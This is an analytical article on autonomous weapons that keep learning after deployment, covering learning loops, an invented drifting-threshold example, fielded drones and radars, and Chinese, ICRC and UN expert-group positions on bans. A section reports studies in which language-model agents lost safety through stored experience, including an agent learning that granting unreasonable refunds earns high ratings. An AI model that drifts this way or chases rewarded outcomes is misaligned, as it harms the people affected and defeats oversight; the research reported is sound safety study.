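# Autonomous weapons that learn after deployment and exceed their designers' expectations

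## How a weapon could go on learning after it is deployed

An autonomous weapon that keeps learning after deployment could start attacking targets its designers never intended. Its commanders would then be relying on test results from before its behavior changed.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), its sensors pick up signals such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and its software compares them with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a military vehicle. The weapon attacks whatever matches. A person switches it on and sets its limits, but doesn't choose the particular vehicle it attacks. Such weapons don't need AI. The ICRC counts anti-missile defences on warships among those already in use, and notes that air-defence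 systems generally run on simple rules.

Developers can replace hand-written rules with a model that learns, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (called parameters or weights). They train the model on examples, such as thousands of labelled pictures of tanks and trucks, adjusting the numbers until most of its answers are right. If the model is frozen, it does not change after this training. A system that learns after deployment changes its own model or rules based on what it encounters in use, which engineers also call online or in situ learning.

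### The learning loop

Learning of this kind runs in a loop, for which Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give a compact formula. Their subject is software agents built on language models, but the formula fits a weapon equally well:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here θᵢ stands for the changeable parts of the system before its i-th task, τᵢ for the record of what it sensed and did during that task, rᵢ for the feedback it received, and f for the rule that uses these three to update the system.

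An armed drone that hunts vehicles and returns to base could learn from each encounter. Its camera captures an image of a truck (the sensor input), and the model turns the image into a score that determines whether the drone attacks or flies on (the action). The drone then receives a feedback signal, a measurement that stands in for success, such as whether the truck stopped moving. The update rule adjusts the model's parameters to make actions that preceded a good signal more likely. The drone then behaves slightly differently when it encounters the next truck, and the outcome of that encounter feeds the next update.

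The designers write f before deployment, but τ and r come from the battlefield, and in part from an enemy who may stage them. The feedback signal is especially weak because a camera can detect that a truck has stopped but cannot easily detect that it belonged to a farmer.

One way a weapon could keep learning is through reinforcement learning, which merges training and use into one phase, according to *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua 2020). The system tries different courses of action in its operating environment and adjusts its own parameters based on the results. Hua's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and soon far surpassed human players. Such systems can find solutions that no human would have thought of, which makes them attractive to a military but also hard to predict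 or explain. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which could lose any number of practice games without harming anyone, a weapon learning by trial and error in combat would harm people when it made errors.

A system can keep learning after deployment even if its model is frozen. Shao and colleagues list memory, tools and workflow, alongside the model, as parts that can change. If the system stores lessons from past tasks and consults them later, those lessons work as new rules.

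### Frozen, retrained and self-updating weapons

Accounts of military AI often treat any surprising or fast-changing weapon as one that learns. Three different things can lie behind the description.

A frozen model can fail when it meets conditions that its training did not cover. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 of a similar failure in combat, in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then veers off at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Such failures can surprise everyone involved, but they can happen without any change in the weapon. Engineers who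 had tested the forest model in a desert beforehand would have seen the same mistakes.

Engineers can also retrain a model between missions. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss a scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors of the autonomous weapons stop recognising them, and the army responds with a software update, possibly within hours. Ukraine's drone makers work in much the same way. They put small models on cheap chips so that they can retrain and replace the models quickly, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Because the weapon's behaviour changes from one version to the next, somebody can test each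 new version before it is used.

A weapon that updates itself in use has no such moment. Only this kind of weapon learns after deployment as defined above. Two identical weapons of this kind sent to different sectors would encounter different vehicles, receive different feedback and gradually come to behave differently.

The trade press does not always distinguish self-updating weapons from systems retrained in other ways. The headline of Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* suggests a self-updating weapon, but the article describes two companies that combine computer-generated training images with retraining at separate military sites.

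There is a reason to keep updating models after deployment, since frozen models become outdated. The usual method of training assumes that the examples represent the conditions of use. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* observes that this rarely holds in defence, where data from operations may be sparse, degraded or deliberately misleading, and it proposes regular updates. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, goes further and rejects the idea that a fixed system is safer, arguing that it will either degrade or need human intervention, each with its own risks. That argument is less decisive for weapons, because a human who has to step in and update a weapon can also check it.

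### An invented example: the drifting threshold

Suppose that an armed ground robot guards a road. This is an invented case, with numbers picked for easy arithmetic. A frozen recognition model gives every passing vehicle a score between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to a military vehicle, and the robot attacks vehicles that score above 0.80. The designers worry that this setting will let too many real targets through, so they allow the robot to adjust one number. After each attack that it records as a success, it lowers the threshold by 0.01. After n recorded successes the threshold is

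T(n) = 0.80 − 0.01n

and after 20 of them it stands at 0.60.

The share of civilian vehicles that score high enough to be attacked is 2% at the original threshold and 10% at 0.60. If 1,000 civilian vehicles use the road, the number at risk rises from 20 to 100. The robot's goal of destroying military vehicles, its recognition model and the traffic have not changed. The 2% figure in the pre-deployment test report was accurate at the time but is now too low by a factor of five.

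If the robot records a success whenever a vehicle stops moving after an attack, it will count destroying a civilian bus as a success. Wrongful attacks then lower the threshold for attacking just as lawful ones do, the lower threshold allows more wrongful attacks, and nothing raises it again. The designers could add a correction for civilian vehicles hit by mistake, but the robot would need a reliable sign that a vehicle was civilian, and if its sensors could detect one, it should not have attacked in the first place. People would usually have to inspect the wreck and supply the correction.

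No competent engineer would knowingly write such a lopsided rule. A real learning system would adjust far more numbers from a richer signal, which might keep it better balanced, but any drift would be much harder to see than a single threshold falling from 0.80 to 0.60.

### Weapons in the field

Russia's V2U drone is the best candidate for an AI-driven autonomous weapon in current combat. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) judges that Russia has "likely" fielded it as a fully autonomous system, despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition and decision software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to steer the drones. A year earlier, in the CSIS report on Ukraine, Bondar had written that autonomy was not yet present on that battlefield.

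A weapon can act alone without learning. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* describes a drone that scans for matches with pre-loaded images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. By this account, people decide before take-off what the V2U will look for. This fits what the Institute for the Study of War assessed more broadly in June 2025, that drones with machine-learning functions perform tasks they were trained for and cannot adapt to battlefield conditions without human fine-tuning.

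Retraining is moving closer to the front and needs fewer people. Bondar describes Mushtra-E, a product from the Russian drone maker Kronshtadt that automatically takes in new imagery from the user's own aircraft, validates it, retrains the recognition model and redeploys the updated model. One version is meant for tactical units in the field, although Bondar found no public confirmation of how widely Kronshtadt's AI software is in service.

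In Sweden, Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) reports a demonstration at −18 °C in which a drone found, ranked and pursued military vehicles with no operator in the loop during the pursuit. Under the company's scheme, ground stations train models on what their own battalion has encountered, pool the resulting updates, and push new versions to drones "without manual intervention". This is the maker's own account, and each drone still flies with the model its ground station sent. But if nobody inspects a new version before it is sent, retraining between missions loses its main safeguard, and for a commander the system differs little from a weapon that updates itself.

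Of the systems in service, Aegis comes nearest to learning after deployment. It is the combat system of US Navy warships, and it tracks incoming missiles and drones and directs the ship's defences against them. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026), a promotional piece by the manufacturer, describes how crews' mission data go to a company centre on land, where specialists process them and produce new "weights" files that help the radar tell real threats from other tracks. This work used to take weeks and now takes hours. The piece opens by stating that Aegis "learns from every mission", though specialists do the retraining. The Navy and the company want to move the work on board the ship, so that learning could happen in almost real time. If they succeed, and if no person has to approve each new file, Aegis would be learning after deployment.

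The public record of 2025 and 2026 contains no confirmed case of a fielded weapon that updates its own targeting model in use. This is probably weak evidence that no such weapon exists. Analysts could infer the V2U's autonomy from parts that were missing in the wreckage, but a capacity to learn would be in the software, which Ukrainian developers, for example, encrypt so that little can be learned from a captured drone. An army that had fielded a self-updating weapon would also have few reasons to announce it.

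### Drift in other learning systems

Because there is no known weapon to study, the evidence on drift comes from software agents. Shao and colleagues took a coding agent built on a large language model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and let it work through three rounds of ordinary programming problems. The agent stored strategies that had helped, but the model itself did not change. They then tested the agent on requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of them before the three rounds and 54.4% afterwards, when it could use its stored strategies. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and to decide each case independently raised refusals only to 66.9%.

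A second test in the same work followed a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of simulated conversations, with ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. The cause, recorded in the logs, was a single rewarded mistake. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and learned that refunds earn high ratings. Ten questions per check is a small sample, so the exact shape of the curve is unreliable, but the cause is clearer. When the researchers let two smaller models train themselves for 200 steps, safety declined gradually instead.

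An agent that learns from experience can become less safe even when all of that experience is harmless. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models whose memories came only from harmless tasks, and all seven became less safe. In one test, simulated household robots received harmful instructions that had played no part in the learning. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as its model, the robot carried out 30.1% of these instructions before it had gathered experience and 36.8% after. To check whether longer prompts caused the increase, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of equal length, and the robot carried out 26.8%. The increase therefore came from the content of the memories, which recorded how to get things done and had almost nothing about when to refrain. Adding records of refusals made the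 agents safer, but they also refused more harmless tasks.

The percentages do not apply to weapons. These agents handle text, and they lost some of their trained habit of refusing harmful requests, which a program that recognises vehicles in images does not have. A single weapon would also gain experience more slowly. A software agent can complete hundreds of tasks in a short time, while an armed robot might make a few attacks in a week and an expendable drone makes only one. Drift from attacks would therefore need either a reusable weapon or a fleet that pools its experience.

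The mechanism in the threshold example does carry over: a record made up of completed actions pushes a system towards acting. The customer-service agent passed every check up to round 50 and failed the next, so a system that has passed repeated inspections may still fail a later one.

### The law and the negotiating forum

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one. The law sets no permitted error rate, so the hypothetical robot's error rate alone does not determine whether it was lawful at 2% or unlawful at 10%.

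States must also review weapons before deploying them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but, as the Lieber Institute article explains, its own policy requires legal review of new and modified weapons. This kind of review is based on the assumption that people make the modifications, so it is awkward to apply to a weapon that modifies itself.

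Diplomats have debated such weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the Convention), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the expert group) met from 2017 to 2026. The group's papers call the weapons LAWS. Since 2018, China has listed "evolution" as one of their defining characteristics, meaning that the device learns by itself and expands its functions beyond human expectations.

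## China's case for treating "evolution" as a mark of weapons to ban

China listed "evolution" among the characteristics of LAWS in a position paper for the expert group's meeting of April 2018 in Geneva. Delegates had yet to agree on what they were there to regulate. Pytlak (2018), in *Still in pursuit of the unizonk*, recalls an earlier session at which China remarked that some were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys. China's own paper proposed five characteristics, which Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, quoted within days. As Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives them, they are:

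- lethality;
- autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets";
- "evolution", meaning that the device learns by itself from its surroundings and gains new functions and abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

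### Expectations and design intent

The definition of "evolution" refers to what people expect, which can differ from what designers intend. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go, as DeepMind intended, but used some moves that people had not foreseen. A weapon could likewise do exactly what its designers intended and still exceed their expectations.

Conversely, a weapon can become more dangerous in a way that might well not count as "evolution". The invented road robot with the drifting threshold ends up putting five times as many civilian vehicles at risk, which nobody wanted. But it follows a formula that its designers could have worked through in advance, and it gains no new function, since it attacks vehicles on the same road as before.

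The wording also leaves open whose expectations matter. A programmer, a tester and a platoon commander will expect different things of the same weapon, and if a developer writes down only vague expectations, the weapon will rarely exceed them. When China restated the definition in 2022, it changed "in a way" to "in a degree", which suggests something measurable, but it did not specify a measure.

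### China's reasoning

China's argument starts with the loss of human control. In the passages Kania quotes from the 2018 paper, China is concerned about whether LAWS can effectively distinguish soldiers from civilians, and it recommends human-machine interaction to prevent indiscriminate killing caused by "breakaway from human control". It also opposes any "prejudged outcome" that might impede AI development.

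China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) treats defining these weapons as the key to any practical control, because the technology has both civilian and military uses and a broader debate would bring more disagreement. It says that autonomy in one link of the "killing chain", which runs from observation to action, need not make a weapon indiscriminate. A general ban could therefore undermine legitimate defence and even the peaceful use of the technology.

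In the 2022 paper, China gives no separate argument for making "evolution" a mark of weapons to ban. It lists better adaptation to a complex, changing environment among the purposes of autonomy, so it can hardly object to learning itself. The most natural reading is that learning becomes unacceptable when it takes a weapon beyond what people foresaw, because they then cannot control it.

### A ban on use only

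The 2018 paper did not call for a treaty, although China had supported a binding protocol in 2016. On 13 April 2018, the last day of the meeting, China said it wanted to negotiate a protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, welcomed the statement the same day and added China to its list of states calling for a ban, which had grown from 22 to 26 that week. France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States rejected negotiating any new law. But according to Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, the campaign's own account of the meeting, China said when asked to clarify that it wanted to ban the use of such weapons but not their development or production.

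Kania points out that, on the day of the statement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The contest is consistent with a ban on use alone, which has a precedent. The Convention's 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which China has cited as a model, forbids the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development. Under a similar rule for autonomous weapons, a state could build a learning weapon, let it learn in exercises and store it, and its neighbours would have to trust the state not to use it in a war.

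### The 2022 revision

In 2018 the five characteristics described LAWS in general, so a weapon that lacked one of them fell outside the talks. In 2022 China used the same five to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and added a class of "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but must remain under human control, be possible to suspend at any time, and comply with humanitarian law. Each state would decide how to regulate its acceptable weapons. This was a step forward, since China now acknowledged that weapons without all five characteristics also need rules. The 2022 paper no longer mentions limiting the ban to use, and it leaves open whether the ban would also cover development.

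The proposed ban covers systems with all five characteristics. China describes its list as "not limited to" these five, but if a weapon must have every listed characteristic to be banned, adding more would narrow the ban rather than widen it.

China also asked for "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution", on the grounds that the technology is still developing. China thus acknowledged that the definition of "evolution" was unfinished four years after it first appeared. A commenter on *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online forum post, asks whether the requirement is vague for agents with external memory. China's text does not settle whether an agent that stores lessons while its model stays frozen counts as learning.

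### Testing the ban on cases

The proposal can be written as an intersection of sets. If L, A, T, I and E are the sets of weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate and capable of "evolution", the banned weapons are

B = L ∩ A ∩ T ∩ I ∩ E

If a weapon must have every characteristic on a list to be banned, adding "evolution" to the list can only narrow the ban. A state that wanted to restrict learning weapons would gain nothing from the addition, because a weapon that learns but lacks even one of the other characteristics would remain permitted.

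The four weapons below are invented. All of them are lethal and work without human control once launched.

| Weapon | Impossible to stop | Indiscriminate | "Evolution" | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that teaches itself new kinds of target but obeys a stop command | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drone that attacks anything warm and cannot receive a stop command | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Drone that cannot be recalled and keeps learning, but attacks only military vehicles | Yes | No | Yes | No |
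| Drone that cannot be recalled, keeps learning and attacks anything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The stop command keeps the first drone out of the ban, but it protects civilians only if someone notices in time that the drone has begun attacking new kinds of targets. An enemy may also jam the radio link. China's text does not settle whether a weapon counts as impossible to terminate when its off switch works on the test range but fails in battle.

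The heat-seeking drone falls between China's two classes. It lacks one characteristic of an unacceptable weapon because it does not learn, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China could reply that humanitarian law already forbids a weapon that attacks anything warm, but the law also forbids every weapon in the unacceptable class, since all of them are indiscriminate. The ban would therefore outlaw hardly any weapons that states may lawfully use today. It could still be worth having, because a specific treaty is easier to invoke than a general principle and could also cover production.

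Russia's V2U drone, the closest real example, also falls outside China's proposed ban. It apparently flies without an operator, but people choose its targets before take-off, so it is neither indiscriminate in China's sense nor capable of "evolution".

### Kania's objection and the delegates' reply

Kania objected in 2018 that a ban on weapons with these characteristics could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise the rest, including fully autonomous ones. A weapon would fall outside the definition if it had a failsafe for shutting it down, or if it combined a little human involvement with an ability to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones.

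Chinese companies' work since then fits the objection. In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group demonstrated Atlas, a swarm system in which one operator directs up to 96 drones. The drones' software is supposed to distinguish targets, divide up tasks and strike on its own. The ban would not cover Atlas, whether or not it learned, because an operator is in charge and the system has some ability to distinguish targets.

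Kania also contrasts the paper with a 2011 dictionary of Chinese military terms, which defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The part Kania quotes doesn't require the weapon to learn or to be impossible to stop. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a dictionary entry has to cover every weapon of its kind, while a ban may cover only the worst of them. Kania also accepts that the Chinese military's thinking has changed since 2011. The contrast does show that the Chinese military already had a much broader concept when China's diplomats chose a narrow one.

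Kania suspects that China may want to put pressure on militaries that answer to public opinion while keeping its own options open. But Kania doubts that the Chinese military would send fully autonomous weapons into battle, because its command culture is centralised and reluctant to give even human subordinates much freedom. Kania mentions a chatbot in China that went offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. A military worried about control may have no use for a weapon that exceeds its designers' expectations, and would then lose little from a ban. The two explanations are compatible. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, surveyed official, military and academic writing in China and found both an insistence on human control led by the Party and a strategic use of ambiguity.

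Chinese delegates reject the charge that the definition is too narrow. In interviews for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023), delegates to the expert group argued that technology was advancing so fast that weapons without any human oversight could soon be a reality, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. *China's position on autonomous weapons* reproduces this passage. If the delegates are right, a definition that covers no existing weapons might soon cover many.

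That is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses such weapons as science fiction, but it addresses only one of the five conditions. A weapon with no human oversight would still fall outside the ban if it did not learn, or if it attacked only soldiers. Qiao-Franco and Bode themselves conclude that the definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for regulation.

### British and French definitions

China was not alone in defining LAWS narrowly. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), which covers the April meeting, includes one description of LAWS as systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" that choose their own course of action without depending on human oversight. The summary doesn't attribute this description to a country, but the wording closely follows the definition of an autonomous system in British military doctrine at the time. Under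 that definition, a drone that chose and attacked its own targets was not autonomous unless it also understood what its commander was trying to achieve, which no weapon could do in 2018. Learning was not part of the test, so a weapon that rewrote its own targeting rules would still not qualify without that understanding.

France's definition came closer to China's "evolution". In 2021 its Defence Ethics Committee reserved the term LAWS for weapons that can change their own operating rules, particularly on attacking targets, beyond a set framework of use, and that can act without commanders assessing the situation at all. This definition is also demanding, because a weapon must meet both conditions, but it is easier to apply than a test of expectations. If people write down the framework before the weapon is used, an inspector can later compare the weapon's behaviour with it.

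### What became of "evolution" in the expert group

In April 2018, states discussed self-learning and self-evolution because, according to the chair's summary, these could allow a machine to "redefine targets". Delegations said that a weapon must not become able to keep changing its own purpose, and the invited experts were asked whether a learning weapon would need a new review each time it was used. But the chair recorded a feeling that the group could leave for later both the "stop button" and the extent to which self-learning should be a characteristic.

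The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), which the group adopted that August, concludes only that self-learning and self-evolution need further study. It explains self-learning as learning without training data fed in from outside, and self-evolution as evolution without human design inputs. Neither description depends on what anyone expected. The road robot would count as self-learning, since it learns from its own attacks, but not as self-evolving, since its designers wrote the rule by which it changes.

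China has not publicly changed its position since. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China kept its five-part threshold through the expert group's 2025 sessions and had not offered a new working paper or changed its rhetoric by early 2026. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again supported a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", which for China means after states agree on how to define the weapons and what the rules should cover. The following month, 156 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution urging the group to complete its work. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against.

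Mako's account ends in March 2026, so it does not cover whether China raised "evolution" again in the group's last session. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. The report's working characterization of autonomous weapons does not include learning as a criterion. China could have blocked the report but did not, so it evidently did not make "evolution" a condition of its agreement.

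## The case for banning weapons whose effects cannot be predicted

The ICRC also wants states to ban some learning weapons, but unlike China, it would judge a weapon by whether its users can foresee its effects. The ICRC's ban could therefore cover the self-teaching drone that China's proposal would permit because the drone obeys a stop command.

### The argument step by step

The fullest version is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the organisation published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026 with a summary and editorial changes. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

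1. An attacker must be able to direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires.
2. Nobody can do either without foreseeing, at least roughly, what the weapon will do.
3. If a weapon's functioning changes after activation, its user may lose that foresight.
4. States should therefore prohibit weapons whose users cannot foresee their effects, including those that become unforeseeable by learning.

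The ICRC regards the duty to direct a weapon and limit its effects as a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, and few governments would dispute it. Autonomy makes foresight necessary because people have to make their legal judgements before they activate the weapon. The ICRC therefore treats every strike as an attack that began at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. It expects the commander to judge at that point every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its use, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

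A commander can predict a weapon's effects only if few things can vary. People can fix the area, the duration and the types of target, but when a weapon learns, its behaviour also varies in ways nobody has fixed. In the notation of the learning loop, the commander assesses the weapon in state θ₀, but the strike comes from state θₙ. The ICRC likens using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to "blind firing".

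The argument is only that learning may make a weapon's effects unpredictable, so it can justify banning only the weapons whose learning does this. If a drone learns to save its battery in a headwind, its commander can foresee whom it will attack just as well as before. In 2021 the ICRC itself limited its concern to changes that affect the use of force.

### What makes a weapon unpredictable

The ICRC developed this argument in stages. In April 2018, days before the meeting at which China presented its five characteristics, the ICRC published a paper on ethics. It reused a passage from that paper in its 2021 position on autonomous weapon systems. In that passage, the ICRC raises the concern that machines would erode human agency, spread moral responsibility too thinly and deny dignity to the people they kill. Together, these concerns might rule out weapons that target people.

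The ICRC addressed the technical side in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a submission to the expert group that drew on a meeting with independent specialists. It distinguished reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A gun that jams once in a hundred firings is somewhat unreliable but fairly predictable. A drone can run for months without a fault and still attack something its user did not intend.

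The submission uses "predictability" in two senses, the broader of which is knowing the outcome. No autonomous weapon is fully predictable in this sense, because its surroundings trigger it. The engineers of a ship's anti-missile gun may know every rule in its software, but the user cannot know in advance which missile it will hit or when. Limiting the weapon's task, area and operating time makes the outcome easier to foresee.

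In the narrow sense, predictability means knowing how a system works. Most machine learning is unpredictable in this sense, unlike systems built on simple rules, because nobody can trace how a large network gets from an image to an answer. The ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with the law "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

On 12 May 2021, the ICRC treated learning during use as a separate problem, which the submission did not do. The ICRC wrote that a weapon's functioning could be opaque because of AI techniques or because it "changes during use", such as when machine learning alters targeting parameters over time. It argued that in either case, neither the lawyers who review the weapon nor the commanders who use it could reasonably determine whether it was lawful.

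Since 2015 the ICRC had urged states to agree on limits, without saying whether these should be law or policy. In the same document it called for binding rules, the first of which was a ban on unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In its view the worst of these weapons are already illegal because they are indiscriminate, and a treaty would make clear which ones they are. The ICRC now also warns that a weapon that learns could change how it functions after an attack has begun, and so apply force in ways its user did not foresee. It concludes that such weapons "would likely be indiscriminate by nature".

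Learning deserves separate treatment because it undermines the usual remedies for the other two problems. Armies can restrict a weapon to surroundings they know, such as open sea far from shipping lanes. They can test an opaque model on thousands of images to learn how often it errs, even if nobody can explain why. But those results no longer apply once the weapon changes, as happened with the road robot whose threshold drifted.

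Learning could make weapons more accurate on average but less predictable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frozen weapon mistakes 3% of civilian vehicles for military ones in every sector. Ten copies of a learning weapon go to ten sectors with equal traffic. Nine improve until they mistake only 1%, while the tenth gets worse because of what it encounters and mistakes 15%. The average is 2.4%, so the learning weapons put fewer civilians at risk overall. But each commander has to judge the attacks in one sector, and none of the ten knows who has the bad copy. Someone who cares only about the total would choose the learning weapons. The ICRC's argument supports choosing the frozen ones, because the law requires a judgement about each attack.

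### Singapore's objection

The main objection is that the law has never required this much foresight. Singapore raised it in the expert group's September 2026 debate on the role of human judgement. According to a United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate wanted the text to keep the word "anticipated" and said that the legal standard "is prospective and not of perfect prediction". The delegate also cited the ICRC's own legal commentaries, which accept that lawyers assess a weapon by its normal or expected use. Britain offered some support, noting that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack, refers to expected effects.

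The ICRC's delegate spoke a little later and did not mention Singapore, but the statement can be read as a reply. The delegate said the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, and so to be able to "anticipate, direct and limit" them, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The delegate added that this was not a new standard, since it followed from existing rules.

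The two sides are close on how predictable a weapon must be. The ICRC's 2021 definition contains the word "sufficiently", and its position paper refers to what a commander could "reasonably anticipate". Canada proposed almost the same phrase in the September debate. Singapore's objection defeats a demand for certainty, but the ICRC does not make that demand. The objection leaves open how much a commander must be able to anticipate about a weapon that changes.

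The objection does expose a weak step in the position paper. The ICRC says that predictions about complex swarms, whose drones may together behave in ways that none was programmed for, would have to rest on probabilities. It then doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. But artillery officers also rely on probabilities, because they know roughly how widely shells scatter around the aiming point, and the law does not forbid artillery on the ground that its effects are predicted this way.

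The argument is stronger if the trouble lies in probabilities that shift. Let q(θ) be the chance that a weapon in state θ strikes a civilian object under given conditions. Tests before deployment estimate q(θ₀), and for a frozen weapon this is also the chance that applies in battle under the same conditions. For a weapon that has updated itself n times, the relevant figure is q(θₙ), which nobody has measured. Its user could still anticipate the effects if the developers could show that

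q(θₙ) ≤ c

for every state that the learning rule can reach, where c is a ceiling set in advance. The law gives no value for c. A learning weapon with such a guarantee would escape much of the ICRC's argument, and one without it would be exposed to the argument in full.

Other delegations disagreed about what must happen after the commander has made a forecast. Pakistan warned that a state could satisfy the draft by deciding in good faith that a weapon would comply, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway pointed out that the duty of constant care requires people to reassess as circumstances change, and wanted them to remain able to act on their judgement. Singapore thought this unworkable for air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that it did not mean constant control, only that people must be able to apply their judgement whenever the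 law requires it. This matters a good deal for a learning weapon, because each update makes the commander's forecast more out of date.

### The expert group's prohibition

The expert group's *Rolling Text* (draft of 18 December 2025) would bar the use of LAWS if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited". The wording resembles the ICRC's, but the two prohibitions differ in scope.

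| | ICRC's proposal, 2021 | Expert group's draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Weapons "designed or used" in an unpredictable manner | Use only |
| What people must be able to do | Understand, predict and explain the effects | Anticipate and limit the effects |
| How well | "Sufficiently" | As humanitarian law requires in the circumstances of use |

Under the group's wording, a state could build and stockpile a learning weapon, as it could under the ban on use that China favoured in 2018. The wording also doesn't require that a weapon's effects be explainable. If testers know how often an opaque model that no longer learns goes wrong, a commander may be able to anticipate its effects without being able to explain any single strike. That might satisfy the group but not the ICRC.

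The group's version is broader in one respect. The heat-seeking drone that fell outside China's ban is easy to understand, and its effects in a town are predictable. It would therefore pass the ICRC's test for unpredictable weapons but fail the group's, because its user cannot limit those effects.

Neither version mentions learning. Under the group's wording, a self-updating weapon might be lawful against warships on an empty sea, since the surroundings would limit the damage however the software changed. Using the same weapon in a city would probably be unlawful. The ICRC's 2021 proposal might also permit the weapon at sea, because that proposal also concerns effects. The summary added in March 2026 is stricter because in it the ICRC asks for a ban on weapons whose "functioning and effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

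The ICRC accepted the group's approach as a starting point. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, it called the prohibition, by then paragraph 32 of the draft report, essential. It read the paragraph together with a separate requirement that the operation of LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It proposed adding a ban on weapons that target people and a restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It did not ask the group to restore its own formula on unpredictable weapons, presumably because it thought that paragraph 32 and the separate requirement together did most of what that formula would have done.

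States then argued over the predictability requirement. Australia and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently" before "predictable", according to another United Nations transcript from the September session. Britain also asked for "sufficiently", and said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. The ICRC had written "adequately predictable" in August. Both sides could therefore accept a qualifier, but nobody proposed a way to measure whether a weapon was predictable enough.

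The group adopted its report on 4 September. Shortly before, according to that day's United Nations transcript, Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among those phrased with "must", which suggests that the drafters had by then replaced "it is prohibited". Türkiye said it understood these paragraphs to reflect states' existing obligations and to create no new ones. On that reading, the prohibition only states the existing law on indiscriminate weapons more clearly.

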